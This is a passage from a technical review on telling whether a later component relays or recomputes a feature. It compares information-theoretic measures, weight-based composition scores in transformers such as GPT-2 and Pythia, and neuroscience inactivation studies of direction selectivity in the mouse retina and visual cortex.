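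Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, apply the same idea to any number of sources. They count information in the target as modified if no single source contains it, and add up all the synergistic parts. They tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that update together according to the states of their neighbours. The amount counted as modified can depend on how much of the receiving cell's past the researcher includes. With 16 past steps, the chaotic rule 30 had 0.81 bits of modified information per update and the complex rule 110 had 0.30. With only one past step, rule 30 stayed at 0.81 but rule 110 rose to 0.90.

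The amount of modified information also depends on which sources the researcher lists. In the example networks, B contains 0.5 bits of modified information if the listed sources are x1 and x2, which is a sensible answer for the recompute network. It contains none if the only source is A, which is sensible for the relay network. But Lizier and colleagues require every listed source to influence the target, so the researcher has to know which sources the later layer reads before calculating the measure. Listing x1, x2 and A together gives zero for all four networks, because A alone contains all the information about B.

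These values use Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy. For each possible value of the target, it takes the amount of information that the less informative source provides, then averages these amounts. Because the measure compares only amounts, it can count different information as redundant. If a target lists two independent bits, for example, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy between them. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, but *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) notes that it isn't always clear which to choose. The number of parts also grows rapidly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. A full decomposition is therefore infeasible for the thousands of features in one layer of a language model.

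### Feature-specific Information Transfer

Neither transfer entropy nor the parts of it described so far refer to a particular feature. An area might send another a great deal of information, none of it about the stimulus that interests the experimenter. Celotto, Bím and colleagues (2023), in *An information-theoretic quantification of the content of communication between brain regions*, therefore define Feature-specific Information Transfer (FIT) from a sender X to a receiver Y about a feature S. It is the smaller of two quantities:

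- the information about S that X's past shares with Y's present and that is missing from Y's past
- the information about Y's present that X's past shares with S and that is missing from Y's past

The first quantity is the redundancy between X's past and Y's present, minus the part that is also redundant with Y's past. On its own, it could exceed the transfer entropy, and it doesn't depend on how X's past and Y's present vary together within trials. The second quantity corrects both problems, so FIT cannot exceed the feature information in X's past, the feature information in Y's present, or the transfer entropy.

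In simulations, transfer entropy rose when X sent Y more stimulus information and also when X sent Y more unrelated noise, whereas FIT rose with the stimulus information and fell with the noise. When X sent stimulus information only during a short window, FIT was significant only in that window, but transfer entropy was significant throughout.

FIT could be positive even if two areas only represent the same stimulus at different times without communicating. To test for this, Celotto and colleagues recalculate FIT after pairing the sender's activity with the receiver's activity from another trial with the same stimulus. This preserves what each area represents but breaks any link between them within trials. In a simulation with a delay but no communication, the test correctly found no transfer. To account for a third area that also sends the feature, they condition on that area's past activity,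 which requires recording it.

They then applied FIT to magnetic recordings from three human visual areas while people judged the contrast of a series of images. In fast (40 to 75 hertz) activity, more stimulus information travelled up the visual hierarchy than down. The upward flow was smaller when the person answered wrongly, whereas transfer entropy didn't differ significantly between correct and wrong answers. In a study of face detection, information about the visibility of one eye in the picture flowed mainly from the opposite side of the brain to the same side, with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, while transfer entropy had no preferred direction. In recordings from rats, sensory information measured with FIT travelled mainly from the thalamus to the cortex, as expected from the anatomy, while transfer entropy was about equally strong in both directions.

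FIT is thus much better than transfer entropy at tracking a chosen feature. But the shuffling test would not rule out an unrecorded fluctuation that affects both areas on the same trial. If both areas derived the feature from the same noisy input and the receiving area did so later, FIT could be significant without any relay.

### Information flow about a message

FIT measures transfer between two areas. Venkatesh and colleagues ask how information about a message M travels through a whole network, in which nodes send signals to one another at successive time steps. They define flow for each connection. A connection E carries information about M if there is some set R of other connections at the same time step, possibly empty, for which

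I(M; signal on E | signals on R) > 0

The condition is necessary because signals can carry a message jointly. Suppose one node sends M XOR Z to a receiver, where Z is a random bit, and another sends Z. Neither signal alone provides any information about M, but the receiver can recover M from the two. If flow required each signal to be informative by itself, the flow of M would seem to stop at one step and resume at the next. Conditioning on all other connections also fails, because a signal adds nothing if one of them carries an exact duplicate. Allowing conditioning on any subset of the other connections avoids both problems. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a node's output depends on M, at least one unbroken path of connections that carry flow under this definition runs from the input to that node.

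Under this definition, the connection that carries only the random bit Z counts as carrying information about M, even though its sender never received M. The paper argues that no purely observational measure could avoid this, because M XOR Z and Z are statistically interchangeable. Each is a fair coin flip independent of M, and the two together reveal M.

They use their idea of derived signals, introduced in the first section, to study the structure of the flow in more detail. Two signals are redundant transmissions if each is derived from the other, so that neither adds anything about M to the other. The idea also resolves the case of Alice and Bob, because everything Bob's signals contain about the message is derived from Alice's earlier signals, while Alice's are not derived from Bob's.

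The definition is difficult to apply because it may require a test for every subset of connections, which Venkatesh and colleagues consider impractical for a fully connected network of more than about six nodes. It also assumes that the experimenter can record each connection separately, whereas neuroscientists usually record the nodes. Transformers present the same difficulty, because every later layer can read the residual stream and its contents don't show which layers use which part. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that if two nodes make the same information available to a third node, regression gives each a weight of one half, even if the third node uses only one of them.

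### Deterministic networks

In an artificial network, the order of the layers determines the direction of influence. Within one forward pass, layer 5 can affect layer 20 but not the reverse, so there is no need to infer direction from time lags. But these methods also require variation that nothing else in the system determines, like that of X in the first Granger example, and no layer has such variation in an ordinary forward pass.

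The four example networks show the consequences. A and B share 0.811 bits in all of them. One might hope to find the source of B by conditioning on either the ingredients x = (x1, x2) or the earlier copy:

I(B; A | x) = 0

I(B; x | A) = 0

Both values are zero in all four networks. The first is zero because the two bits fix A, so A adds no information about B. Taken alone, this could be mistaken for evidence that B comes from the ingredients. The second is zero because A fixes B on every normal input, which could equally be mistaken for evidence of relay. Conditioning on only part of the input gives a positive value, I(B; A | x1) = 0.5 bits, but this is also the same in every network.

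Partial information decomposition describes the situation accurately but doesn't resolve it. With A and the pair x as the two sources, all 0.811 bits about B are redundant. Gutknecht and colleagues offer two summary measures that don't require choosing a definition of redundancy. The average degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that can provide a typical piece of information, and the average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose loss would make it unavailable. For B, these are 2 and 0 in all four networks. But in the both-routes network, setting either A or the ingredients to zero would turn B off. A vulnerability of 0 means that an observer who could no longer see one source could still work out B from the other, not that the network would still produce B if that source were set to zero.

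Transfer entropy requires a choice about what counts as the receiver's past. If it is the whole residual stream just before the later layer, the stream already determines what that layer writes, so the transfer entropy from every earlier layer is zero. A layer that refreshes a feature reads a copy already in the stream, so its new copy adds no information by this measure. If the receiver is only the feature B, there is no past to condition on, because B has no value before the later layer writes it. The transfer entropy from A is then 0.811 bits in all four networks. With either choice, transfer entropy is the same for relay and recomputation.

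The shuffling test for FIT fails for a similar reason. Suppose S is the feature x1 AND x2, and the test pairs A from one run with B from another run that has the same S. Since A and B both equal S, shuffling leaves the data unchanged, and the test detects no transfer even in the relay network. With a broader feature, such as whether a text is in French, shuffling would pair A and B from different texts, so their details would no longer match. But within each run both layers process the same text, so a link between A and B could still come from that text.

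Treating successive tokens as time steps would give each layer a series of activations, but the layers would still share their input. A token that affects a late layer through attention can also affect an early one, as z affected both signals in the second Granger example. Conditioning on all the tokens would again reduce every measure to zero.

### A test by pruning

Information measures might still be useful in practice if connections that carry more information about a feature also tend to matter more for the output. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested this on small trained networks. Each network classified examples from a biased data set, and the researchers measured two flows, one about the correct label and one about a protected attribute such as sex. They treated the input as random, since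 the networks themselves were deterministic. The flow at a node was the largest value of

I(M; node's activation | activations of other nodes in the layer)

over all subsets of the other nodes. To get the flow on an outgoing connection, they multiplied this value by the size of the connection's weight. They estimated the information from the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, an accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits.

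The first experiment used 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of three neurons, all trained on the same artificial data from different random starting weights. The researchers removed one connection at a time. Removing connections with larger flows about the label tended to reduce accuracy more, and removing those with larger flows about the protected attribute tended to reduce bias more. A straight line fitted to these results left most of the variation unexplained. The relation was stronger in networks of the same size trained to predict income from US census data.

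They also weakened connections gradually, starting with those with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On the artificial data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Starting with the lowest ratio instead left accuracy steady at first and increased bias. The researchers suspect that other connections compensated for the weakened ones, which would mean that the networks had redundant routes to the label.

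In a larger network, with five hidden layers of six neurons each, trained on images of handwritten digits, weakening groups of connections or nodes gave similar trade-offs. But the flow on a single connection poorly predicted the effect of removing it. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that single connections matter little in a network of that size. They conclude that information flow can suggest targets for intervention, which their results support for groups of connections in small networks. Language models are far larger, so the flow on a single connection is unlikely to predict much there.

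Two counterexamples in the same paper show why flow and the effect of an intervention can disagree. In one, a node carries no information about M but gates another node that does. Let W be 0 or −2 with equal probability, independently of the random bit M, and let the output be ReLU(M + W). The output equals M when W is 0 and equals 0 when W is −2, so it carries 0.31 bits about M. Removing the gate raises this to 1 bit, although the flow of M through the gate was zero.

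The other counterexample is a node that carries a lot of information about M but has outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. The early feature A in the recompute network is such a node with respect to B. It has the same 0.811 bits about the feature as in the relay network, but the later layer gives it no weight. Multiplying this information by the weight gives a flow from A to B of zero in the recompute network and 0.811 in the relay network, where the weight is 1, so only the weight distinguishes the two networks in this example.

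## What the weights say about possible routes

A network's weights are like a brain's anatomy. Nerve fibres run from V1 to V2, so V1 could plausibly influence V2 directly, while an area with no fibres to V2 could influence it only through other areas. Anatomists know a brain's connections incompletely, but anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight exactly without running it.

In a transformer, every later component reads the same residual stream, so no dedicated connection links one component to another. How strongly one component's output directly affects a later component depends instead on the angle between the direction in which the first writes and the direction in which the second reads. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier component's output weights by the later component's input weights and call the product virtual weights. If the product is zero, nothing the earlier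 component writes reaches the later one directly.

### The composition score

Let W be the matrix of the component that writes and R the matrix of the component that reads. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for pairs of attention heads, is

C = ‖R·W‖ / (‖R‖·‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and doubling all the weights of either component doesn't change it.

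Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and a component writes along (2, 0). Three possible readers then score as follows:

| Reader | Input weights | What it receives | C | C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the writer | (3, 0) | 6 | 6/(3·2) = 1 | 1 |
| At right angles to the writer | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads both dimensions equally | Identity matrix | (2, 0) | 2/(√2·2) = 0.71 | 0.5 |

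The last reader receives the whole signal but scores only 0.71, because it also reads everything else in the stream. The score therefore reflects how selective the reader is for what the writer writes, so a middling score doesn't mean the signal fails to arrive.

Attention heads read through three channels, each with its own score. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and values determine what it takes. A head can copy a feature only through the value channel. An earlier feature read through the queries or keys can control which positions the head attends to without being passed on.

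In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found a strong key channel from a head that attends to the previous token to several induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It can do this because the previous-token head has labelled each position with the token before it. A software bug affected the original scores, but the corrected scores still show this link, along with others, including one from a second head that two of the induction heads rely on.

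### Low-rank channels between heads

The score works less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. A head in this model can carry 64 directions, so a signal that uses one or two of them hardly affects the score. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-1 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and scored the parts separately.

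The main test used sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 make a later "mover" head attend less to John, so that it copies Mary. One part of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a score with the mover head that was five standard deviations above the average for the parts of head 8.6. Two parts of a head that detects repeated tokens linked that head to the inhibition heads.

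To check that these channels matter, Merullo and colleagues zeroed single parts of the weights and measured how much more the mover head attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Removing the best-scoring part of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though for one head it had little effect. They also replaced a head's output with a point on the line along which its best-scoring part writes. Moving the point one way suppressed the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way suppressed the second, whichever names they were.

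This channel carries a position into the mover head's queries. The name itself comes from the place where "Mary" appears. Strong composition with the mover head therefore doesn't mean that that head relays the inhibition signal.

Merullo and colleagues found that no part of the key channel from a previous-token head to an induction head stands out. One likely reason is that the channel has to carry a token's identity, which requires many directions.

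### The communication map

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible link in a model. The coupling coefficient uses the same formula as the composition score, but the writer or reader can also be a single MLP neuron or one of the matrices that connect the stream to the model's inputs and outputs. For two neurons, C is simply the size of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In general,

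C² = Σ pₖ·qₗ·cos²θₖₗ, summed over all k and l

where pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's on its l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two. The shares pₖ add up to 1, as do the shares qₗ, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

The chance level for C² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and any weighted average of them also has an expected value of 1/d. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, which gives an expected C² of 0.0013 and a typical C of about 0.036. In the two-dimensional example, the chance level for C² is 1/2, which is also the score of the reader that received everything, so a score at chance does not prove that two components are disconnected.

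Wang mapped three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest has 134 billion candidate links, almost all between neurons, and its map took 11 minutes to compute on one consumer graphics card. Averaged over the three channels, 70 to 89% of head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from chance. In models with random initial weights, only about 5% were. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

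| Channel | Pairs well above chance | Pairs well below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

The value channel, through which a head could relay a feature's content, was mostly below chance in all seven models. Heads tend to take their content from directions that earlier heads don't write in, and Wang does not establish why. In Pythia-160m, this pattern developed mainly after the first thousand training steps, by which time most key and query pairs were already above chance.

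In GPT-2 Small, the share of neurons that read the token embedding more than expected by chance, minus the share that read it less, rose from 8% in the first layer to 88% in the last. This could mean that late neurons are well placed to recompute information from the original tokens. But they may instead be reading predictions that earlier layers have written, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them.

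The ranking of the strongest links, which a researcher would examine first, depends on the score. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score depends mostly on a few large directions and changes when researchers preprocess the weights. Their alternative adds up the squared cosines between the two heads' subspaces and ignores the size of the weights. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.84 to 0.89 over all head pairs in GPT-2 Small, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either score.

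### Removing a community and a subspace

To test the map, Wang linked the heads of GPT-2 Small whose coupling was unusually high for their channel and distance, then divided the graph into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads that Wang had identified by their behaviour. Each test prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Since random tokens are unpredictable, if the model predicts the second block better than the first, the improvement must come from copying.

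Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and fixing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. These two shares add up to 133.7%, far more than the 94.7% for all 30 heads, so the heads' contributions overlap.

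The effect was similarly large in five more models, but the controls weren't always clean. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets of heads destroyed 64 to 97% of the improvement, so that result means little. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, though removing the same number of heads from outside it destroyed only 2.9% of the improvement.

Wang also searched for stream directions that many heads share. Wang summed each direction's squared coupling with the matrices of all the heads and with the input and output matrices, kept the ten leading directions, and selected the two most closely tied to a token's position rather than its identity. Removing these two directions from the stream before every layer destroyed 82 to 96% of the copying improvement in six models. Removing two random dimensions destroyed at most 3%.

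The deletion's effect is more specific to copying in GPT-2 than in Pythia. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models (each nat multiplies perplexity by 2.7). Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text, not just their ability to copy. Pythia also has no matrix of position embeddings, so the method had to estimate its positional directions from activations.

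Both experiments support the idea that weights can reveal which components work together. They don't identify the features that pass between those components, because a score for two whole heads combines up to 64 directions on each side.

### The input weights of the later writer

A researcher who knows the relevant directions can check whether the component that writes the later feature could read the earlier copy, the ingredients, or both. The researcher first finds that component by splitting the sum of writes along the later feature's direction into each component's contribution, then multiplies the component's input weights by the direction of the earlier copy and by the directions of the ingredients.

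In the four example networks, suppose that x1, x2 and A have perpendicular directions in the stream. The MLP neurons that write B then have these weights:

| Network | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Weight on A | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recompute | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either-route, main neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either-route, backup neuron | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both-routes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

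All four networks can be told apart by their weights. Even the backup neuron in the either-route network can be found this way. Its input, x1 + x2 − A − 1, never rises above zero in a normal run, so the neuron stays silent and recordings of normal runs would not show its purpose.

Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero. In GPT-2 Small, a cosine of 0.036 between a neuron's input weights and a feature's direction is about what chance would produce, so only a much larger cosine is good evidence of a connection. How much the feature varies also matters, because a weight of 0.1 on a feature that varies by 50 units has more effect than a weight of 1 on a feature that varies by 2.

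Comparing the directions a neuron reads and writes can help identify a refresh. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons this way. An enrichment neuron writes along the direction it reads, as a refresh would, while a depletion neuron writes in the opposite direction, which weakens the feature. An orthogonal-output neuron writes at right angles to every direction it reads, so it may be computing a new feature or copying an old one into a new direction.

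Gated neurons have two sets of input weights and multiply the two results. Some of these neurons write along one of the directions they read, but only when a feature in another direction opens the gate. If that other feature is weakly negative, the neuron's effect reverses, so the same neuron can strengthen a feature in some texts and weaken it in others.

### Channels without traffic

Wang describes the map as showing possible connections, whether or not the model uses them. A channel carries nothing if the writer is inactive, if the reading head attends to other positions, or if the reading neuron stays below its threshold. Some evidence suggests that strong channels between neurons are in use. In GPT-2 Small, 2,066 pairs of neurons had a cosine of at least 0.5 between the writer's output and the reader's input. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation for these pairs was 0.31,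 compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But a common cause could also produce these correlations.

Even a strong channel may not be necessary. In Wang's map of GPT-2 Small, the previous-token head 4.11 was the strongest key-channel writer into all five induction heads. Removing it alone reduced the copying improvement by only 1.9%, presumably because other heads could supply the same information.

The nonlinear response of MLP neurons is a further obstacle. Suppose that a neuron has the same three input weights as in the both-routes network, but a constant of −1 and an output weight of 1/2. It computes

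B = ReLU(x1 + x2 + A − 1) / 2

which also gives the right answer on every normal input. If someone sets A to zero when both bits are 1, B falls to 1/2, whereas in the both-routes network it falls to 0. The two neurons read exactly the same directions, so alignment alone can't predict what happens when the copy disappears. Real features are harder still, since a dictionary feature may combine the outputs of a great many neurons, each with its own threshold.

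### False matches from overlapping directions

A model has far more features than its stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If the earlier copy has a cosine of 0.3 with one of its ingredients, a neuron that reads only the ingredient will also have a weight of 0.3 on the copy. Changing the copy would then affect the neuron slightly, even if this connection does nothing useful.

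Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a next token was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweighed it, so it affected predictions about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN", and any changes it did cause made the predictions worse.

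Turner and colleagues then ranked the virtual weights by their effect on the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more at every level of pruning. However, size was sometimes informative, as the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to sensible next tokens.

Routes can also cancel each other. One feature in the same model was active mainly on line breaks, yet its largest positive direct weights came from token positions. The attention heads supplied almost exactly the opposite positional input, so the total positional input was roughly constant. Someone who looked only at the direct weights would have thought that the feature depended on position.

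### Routes through other components

A weight of zero on the earlier copy rules out only a direct read. Suppose layer 12 reads the copy and writes it in a new direction, which layer 20 reads. The composition score between the first writer and layer 20 can then be zero even though the feature is relayed. Finding this route requires multiplying three matrices, with layer 12's in the middle. For attention heads linked by their value channels, Elhage and colleagues call the combination a virtual attention head. An MLP layer has no fixed matrix to put in the middle, because its response depends on the input.

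A researcher can also mistake recomputation for relay. Layer 20 might read only a finished copy of the feature, which looks like relay, even though layer 12 recomputed that copy from the ingredients. If layer 12 wrote its copy along the same direction as the layer-5 copy, layer 20's input weights couldn't separate the two, because the stream contains only their sum. The researcher would have to repeat the analysis on layer 12's input weights.

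The number of possible routes doubles with each intermediate layer, because a signal can pass through the layer or skip it. The 14 layers between layers 5 and 20 therefore allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, routes, even if each layer counts as a single component. As Wang notes, normalization doesn't change the order of the links into a given reader, but it makes the strength of a longer chain uncertain at every step. Weights can narrow the list of routes to test, but finding which ones the network uses requires changing its activations.

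## Silencing a source area in the brain

Neuroscientists can test whether a brain uses a possible route by silencing the source area while recording from the target. If a feature then disappears from the target, the target depended on something from the source. That may have been the computed feature, the information needed to compute it, or just enough excitation for the target to fire at all. The interpretation therefore depends on what the experimenter removed as well as how the target changed.

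### Methods of inactivation

| Method | What it removes | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | All tissue in the damaged region | Permanent |
| Cooling | Activity of all neurons under the probe | Minutes, reversible |
| Muscimol, a drug | Activity of all types of neuron near the injection | Minutes to hours |
| Chemogenetics | Activity of neurons with an engineered receptor, which a drug switches on | Minutes to hours |
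| Optogenetics | Activity in the lit region, or of one cell type | Milliseconds |
| Toxin aimed at one cell type | Those cells only | Permanent, from the injection onwards |
| Mutation | The work of one gene, and sometimes a single feature | Lifelong |

Huang, Wang and Dreher (2017) describe a typical cooling procedure in *Silencing “Top-Down” Cortical Signals Affects Spike-Responses of Neurons*. They cooled a silver probe on a cat's cortex to 10°C within two minutes and recorded for 15 to 18 minutes. They then rewarmed the probe and repeated the tests for up to an hour, so each neuron served as its own control.

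In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. To silence a patch of cortex, they usually put the protein in inhibitory neurons, which silence nearby neurons when lit. In mouse visual cortex, this can stop about 99% of the spikes that an image evokes.

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a trade-off common to all these methods. Silencing the whole area risks affecting its neighbours, which would exaggerate the area's role. If part of the area stays active, that part may be enough to perform the area's function, and the experimenter would then underestimate its role.

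### Direction selectivity and the retina

The visual system of the mouse offers a good test of relay against recomputation. A direction-selective neuron responds more strongly to motion in one direction than in the opposite one. A common measure is

DSI = (Rₚ − Rₙ) / (Rₚ + Rₙ)

where Rₚ is the response to the preferred direction and Rₙ the response to the opposite one. The index is 0 if the two are equal and 1/3 if the first is twice the second.

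In mice, direction selectivity first appears in the retina. Starburst amacrine cells there inhibit some of the ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, more strongly for motion in one direction. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) are also direction-selective. They could inherit this selectivity from the retina or compute it again from the changing position of the light, which other ganglion cells signal.

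Silencing the eye would remove both the retinal feature and the signals from which the cortex could recompute it, so the experiment could not show whether the cortex relays the feature or recomputes it. A better experiment leaves the retina responding to motion but stops it from distinguishing directions. Hillier, Fiscella and colleagues (2017), in *Causal evidence for retina-dependent and -independent visual motion computations in mouse cortex*, did this in two ways. In some mice, a mutation in the gene *Frmd7* abolished direction selectivity along the horizontal axis only, and the affected ganglion cells fired for motion in every direction. In others, killing the starburst cells with a toxin reduced selectivity for all directions.

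In normal mice, an unusually large share of direction-selective cells in the upper layers of V1 preferred posterior motion, the backward flow of the scene as the animal moves forward. After either disruption, this excess disappeared and responses to fast motion weakened. Other cortical cells remained direction-selective. Medical Xpress' *Computations of visual motion in the brain* (2017) describes this remaining selectivity as a second form, independent of the retinal computation and spread more evenly across directions.

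### Following the disruption through the cortex

Rasmussen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *A segregated cortical stream for retinal direction selectivity*, used the same two disruptions and compared their effects in two visual areas beyond V1, the rostrolateral area (RL) and the posteromedial area (PM). They imaged neurons that fluoresce when active while mice viewed gratings drifting in 12 directions. The gratings had 0.03 cycles per degree of visual angle and moved at 10 to 60 degrees per second (0.3 to 1.8 cycles per second).

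| Neurons | Measure | Control mice | Disrupted mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, *Frmd7* mutation | Direction-selective cells that prefer posterior motion, at 40 degrees per second | 48.1% | 29.3% |
| RL, starburst cells killed in adulthood | Same measure, in awake mice | 29% | 19.4% |
| V1 cells that project to RL, *Frmd7* mutation | Cells that are direction-selective | 60% | 34% |
| Thalamic endings in upper V1, *Frmd7* mutation | Direction-selective endings that respond more at 40 than at 10 degrees per second | 36.9% | 17.1% |

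The mutation had no significant effect on PM, on the share of direction-selective cells among V1 cells that project to PM, or on direction-selective cells in layer 4 of V1, the main layer for input from the thalamus. Responses to vertical motion stayed normal in the retina and in RL.

The affected cells form a plausible route from the retina through the thalamus to the upper layers of V1 and on to RL, bypassing layer 4. Anatomical evidence supports the route as far as V1. In *Dedicated circuit links direction selective retinal ganglion cells*, Cruz-Martín, El-Danaf and colleagues traced a pathway from direction-selective ganglion cells to the superficial layers of V1, separate from the pathway that carries information not tuned to direction into deeper layers. Rasmussen and colleagues couldn't exclude another route to RL through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that also receives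 retinal input.

The effect of the disruption depended strongly on speed. In normal mice, RL cells showed no significant preference for posterior motion at 10 degrees per second but a clear one at 40. Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the cells by their responses and found that one group, whose members responded more strongly as speed increased, made up 39% of direction-selective RL cells in control mice and 16% in mutants. Because they chose this group for being smaller in mutants, the percentages probably exaggerate the loss, but the averages over all cells also show the link with speed. If they had tested only slow gratings, they could have concluded that RL does not depend on the retinal computation.

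This experiment comes close to the first counterfactual question, in which the earlier copy changes and the ingredients do not. But the mutation also weakened the retina's responses to fast horizontal motion, so part of the effect on the cortex could come from weaker input rather than from the loss of direction information. Because the experiment compared different animals, it also can't show whether a typical RL cell combines a retinal signal with one computed in the cortex, or whether some cells rely on the retina and others don't.

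### Recomputation in layer 4

If layer 4 doesn't need the retina's direction signal, it must get its direction selectivity another way. Researchers have isolated the thalamic input to layer 4 by silencing the visual cortex with light while recording the currents entering a single layer-4 neuron. Silencing removed about 65% of the excitation, so roughly a third came from the thalamus.

About 80 thalamic neurons excite each of these cortical neurons. Most thalamic neurons have little direction selectivity of their own. In one sample, only 22 of 177 had a direction selectivity index above 0.3. Thalamic neurons differ in the position they respond to and how quickly they respond, and these differences are enough to compute direction.

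Suppose input P responds 100 milliseconds after light reaches its position, and input Q, at a neighbouring position, responds after 50 milliseconds. An object takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two positions.

- Moving from P to Q, it triggers P's response at 100 milliseconds and Q's at 50 + 50 = 100. The two add up to a large peak.
- Moving from Q to P, it triggers Q's response at 50 milliseconds and P's at 50 + 100 = 150. The peak is half as high, although the total excitation is the same.

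The recordings fit this scheme. Total thalamic excitation differed little between the two directions, but it rose and fell more sharply in one. The mechanism also depends on speed. If the object moves twice as fast, the responses are 25 milliseconds apart in one direction and 75 in the other, so they no longer coincide exactly in either.

Layer 4 thus appears to recompute direction from inputs that mostly lack it. Two different experiments make the evidence fairly strong. Layer 4 is unchanged when the retinal feature is removed, and silencing the rest of the cortex reveals thalamic input from which layer 4 can build the feature. The second experiment alone would have shown only that thalamic input is enough to produce a direction bias, because a cell's spikes normally also depend on the cortex, which supplies two thirds of its excitation.

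Chen, Kloos and colleagues, in *Thalamic activation of the visual cortex at the single-synapse level*, combined cortical silencing with imaging of single synapses to study orientation, the tilt of an edge. The Transmitter's *Research image of inputs into a single neuron* reports that the synapses with an orientation preference came from other cortical neurons, not from the thalamus. The cortex therefore seems to compute orientation, too, from thalamic input rather than receive it already computed.

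### Inheritance and amplification elsewhere

Other parts of the visual system depend much more on the retina's direction signal. *Individual thalamic inhibitory interneurons are functionally specialized toward distinct visual features* reports that, among direction-selective inhibitory neurons near the surface of the thalamus, the *Frmd7* mutation reduced the share that preferred horizontal motion from 46.8% to 2.8%. In *Retinal origin of direction selectivity in the superior colliculus*, Shi, Barchini and colleagues (2017) isolated the retinal input to single neurons of the colliculus and found that it was already direction-selective. The colliculus amplified this input linearly, which makes this a refresh.

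Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a later step in cats (*Cortical direction selectivity increases from the input to the output layers*). They passed electrodes through the layers of areas 17 and 18, the early visual cortex, and compared the input layers (4 and 6) with the output layers (2/3 and 5). Responses began after about 39 milliseconds in the input layers and 52 in the output layers. The median direction selectivity index rose from 0.26 in the input layers to 0.46 in the output layers, so the preferred direction evoked about 2.7 times the response of the opposite direction, up from about 1.7 times. The output layers preserved the full response to the preferred direction and weakened responses to other directions.

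Dai and colleagues only recorded activity. Their results suggest that the output layers partly inherit their selectivity, but the two sets of layers could agree in the same way if both computed direction from the same inputs. The selectivity indices of the two sets were strongly correlated over 25 electrode placements (0.71). Among pairs of strongly selective sites, one in each set, 89% had preferred directions within 30 degrees of each other. Pairs of sites within the output layers matched about equally often (87%), and neurons in the same vertical column of a cat's cortex tend to share a preferred direction.

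Dai and colleagues note that in mice, by contrast, the preferred direction of neurons in layer 2/3 does not correlate with that of the layer-4 neurons that provide their input. So there is no single answer to whether the cortex inherits direction selectivity. In mice, some upper-layer cells rely on the retina for fast posterior motion, while layer 4 recomputes direction.

### Destroying a cell or removing its feature

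Work on the retina shows how much the choice of disruption can change the conclusion. Killing the starburst cells abolishes direction selectivity in the ganglion cells, which suggests that the ganglion cells simply inherit it. In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) kept the starburst cells alive and active but made their output almost equal for all directions. A selectivity index for the inhibition they sent fell from 0.33 in normal mice to 0.07.

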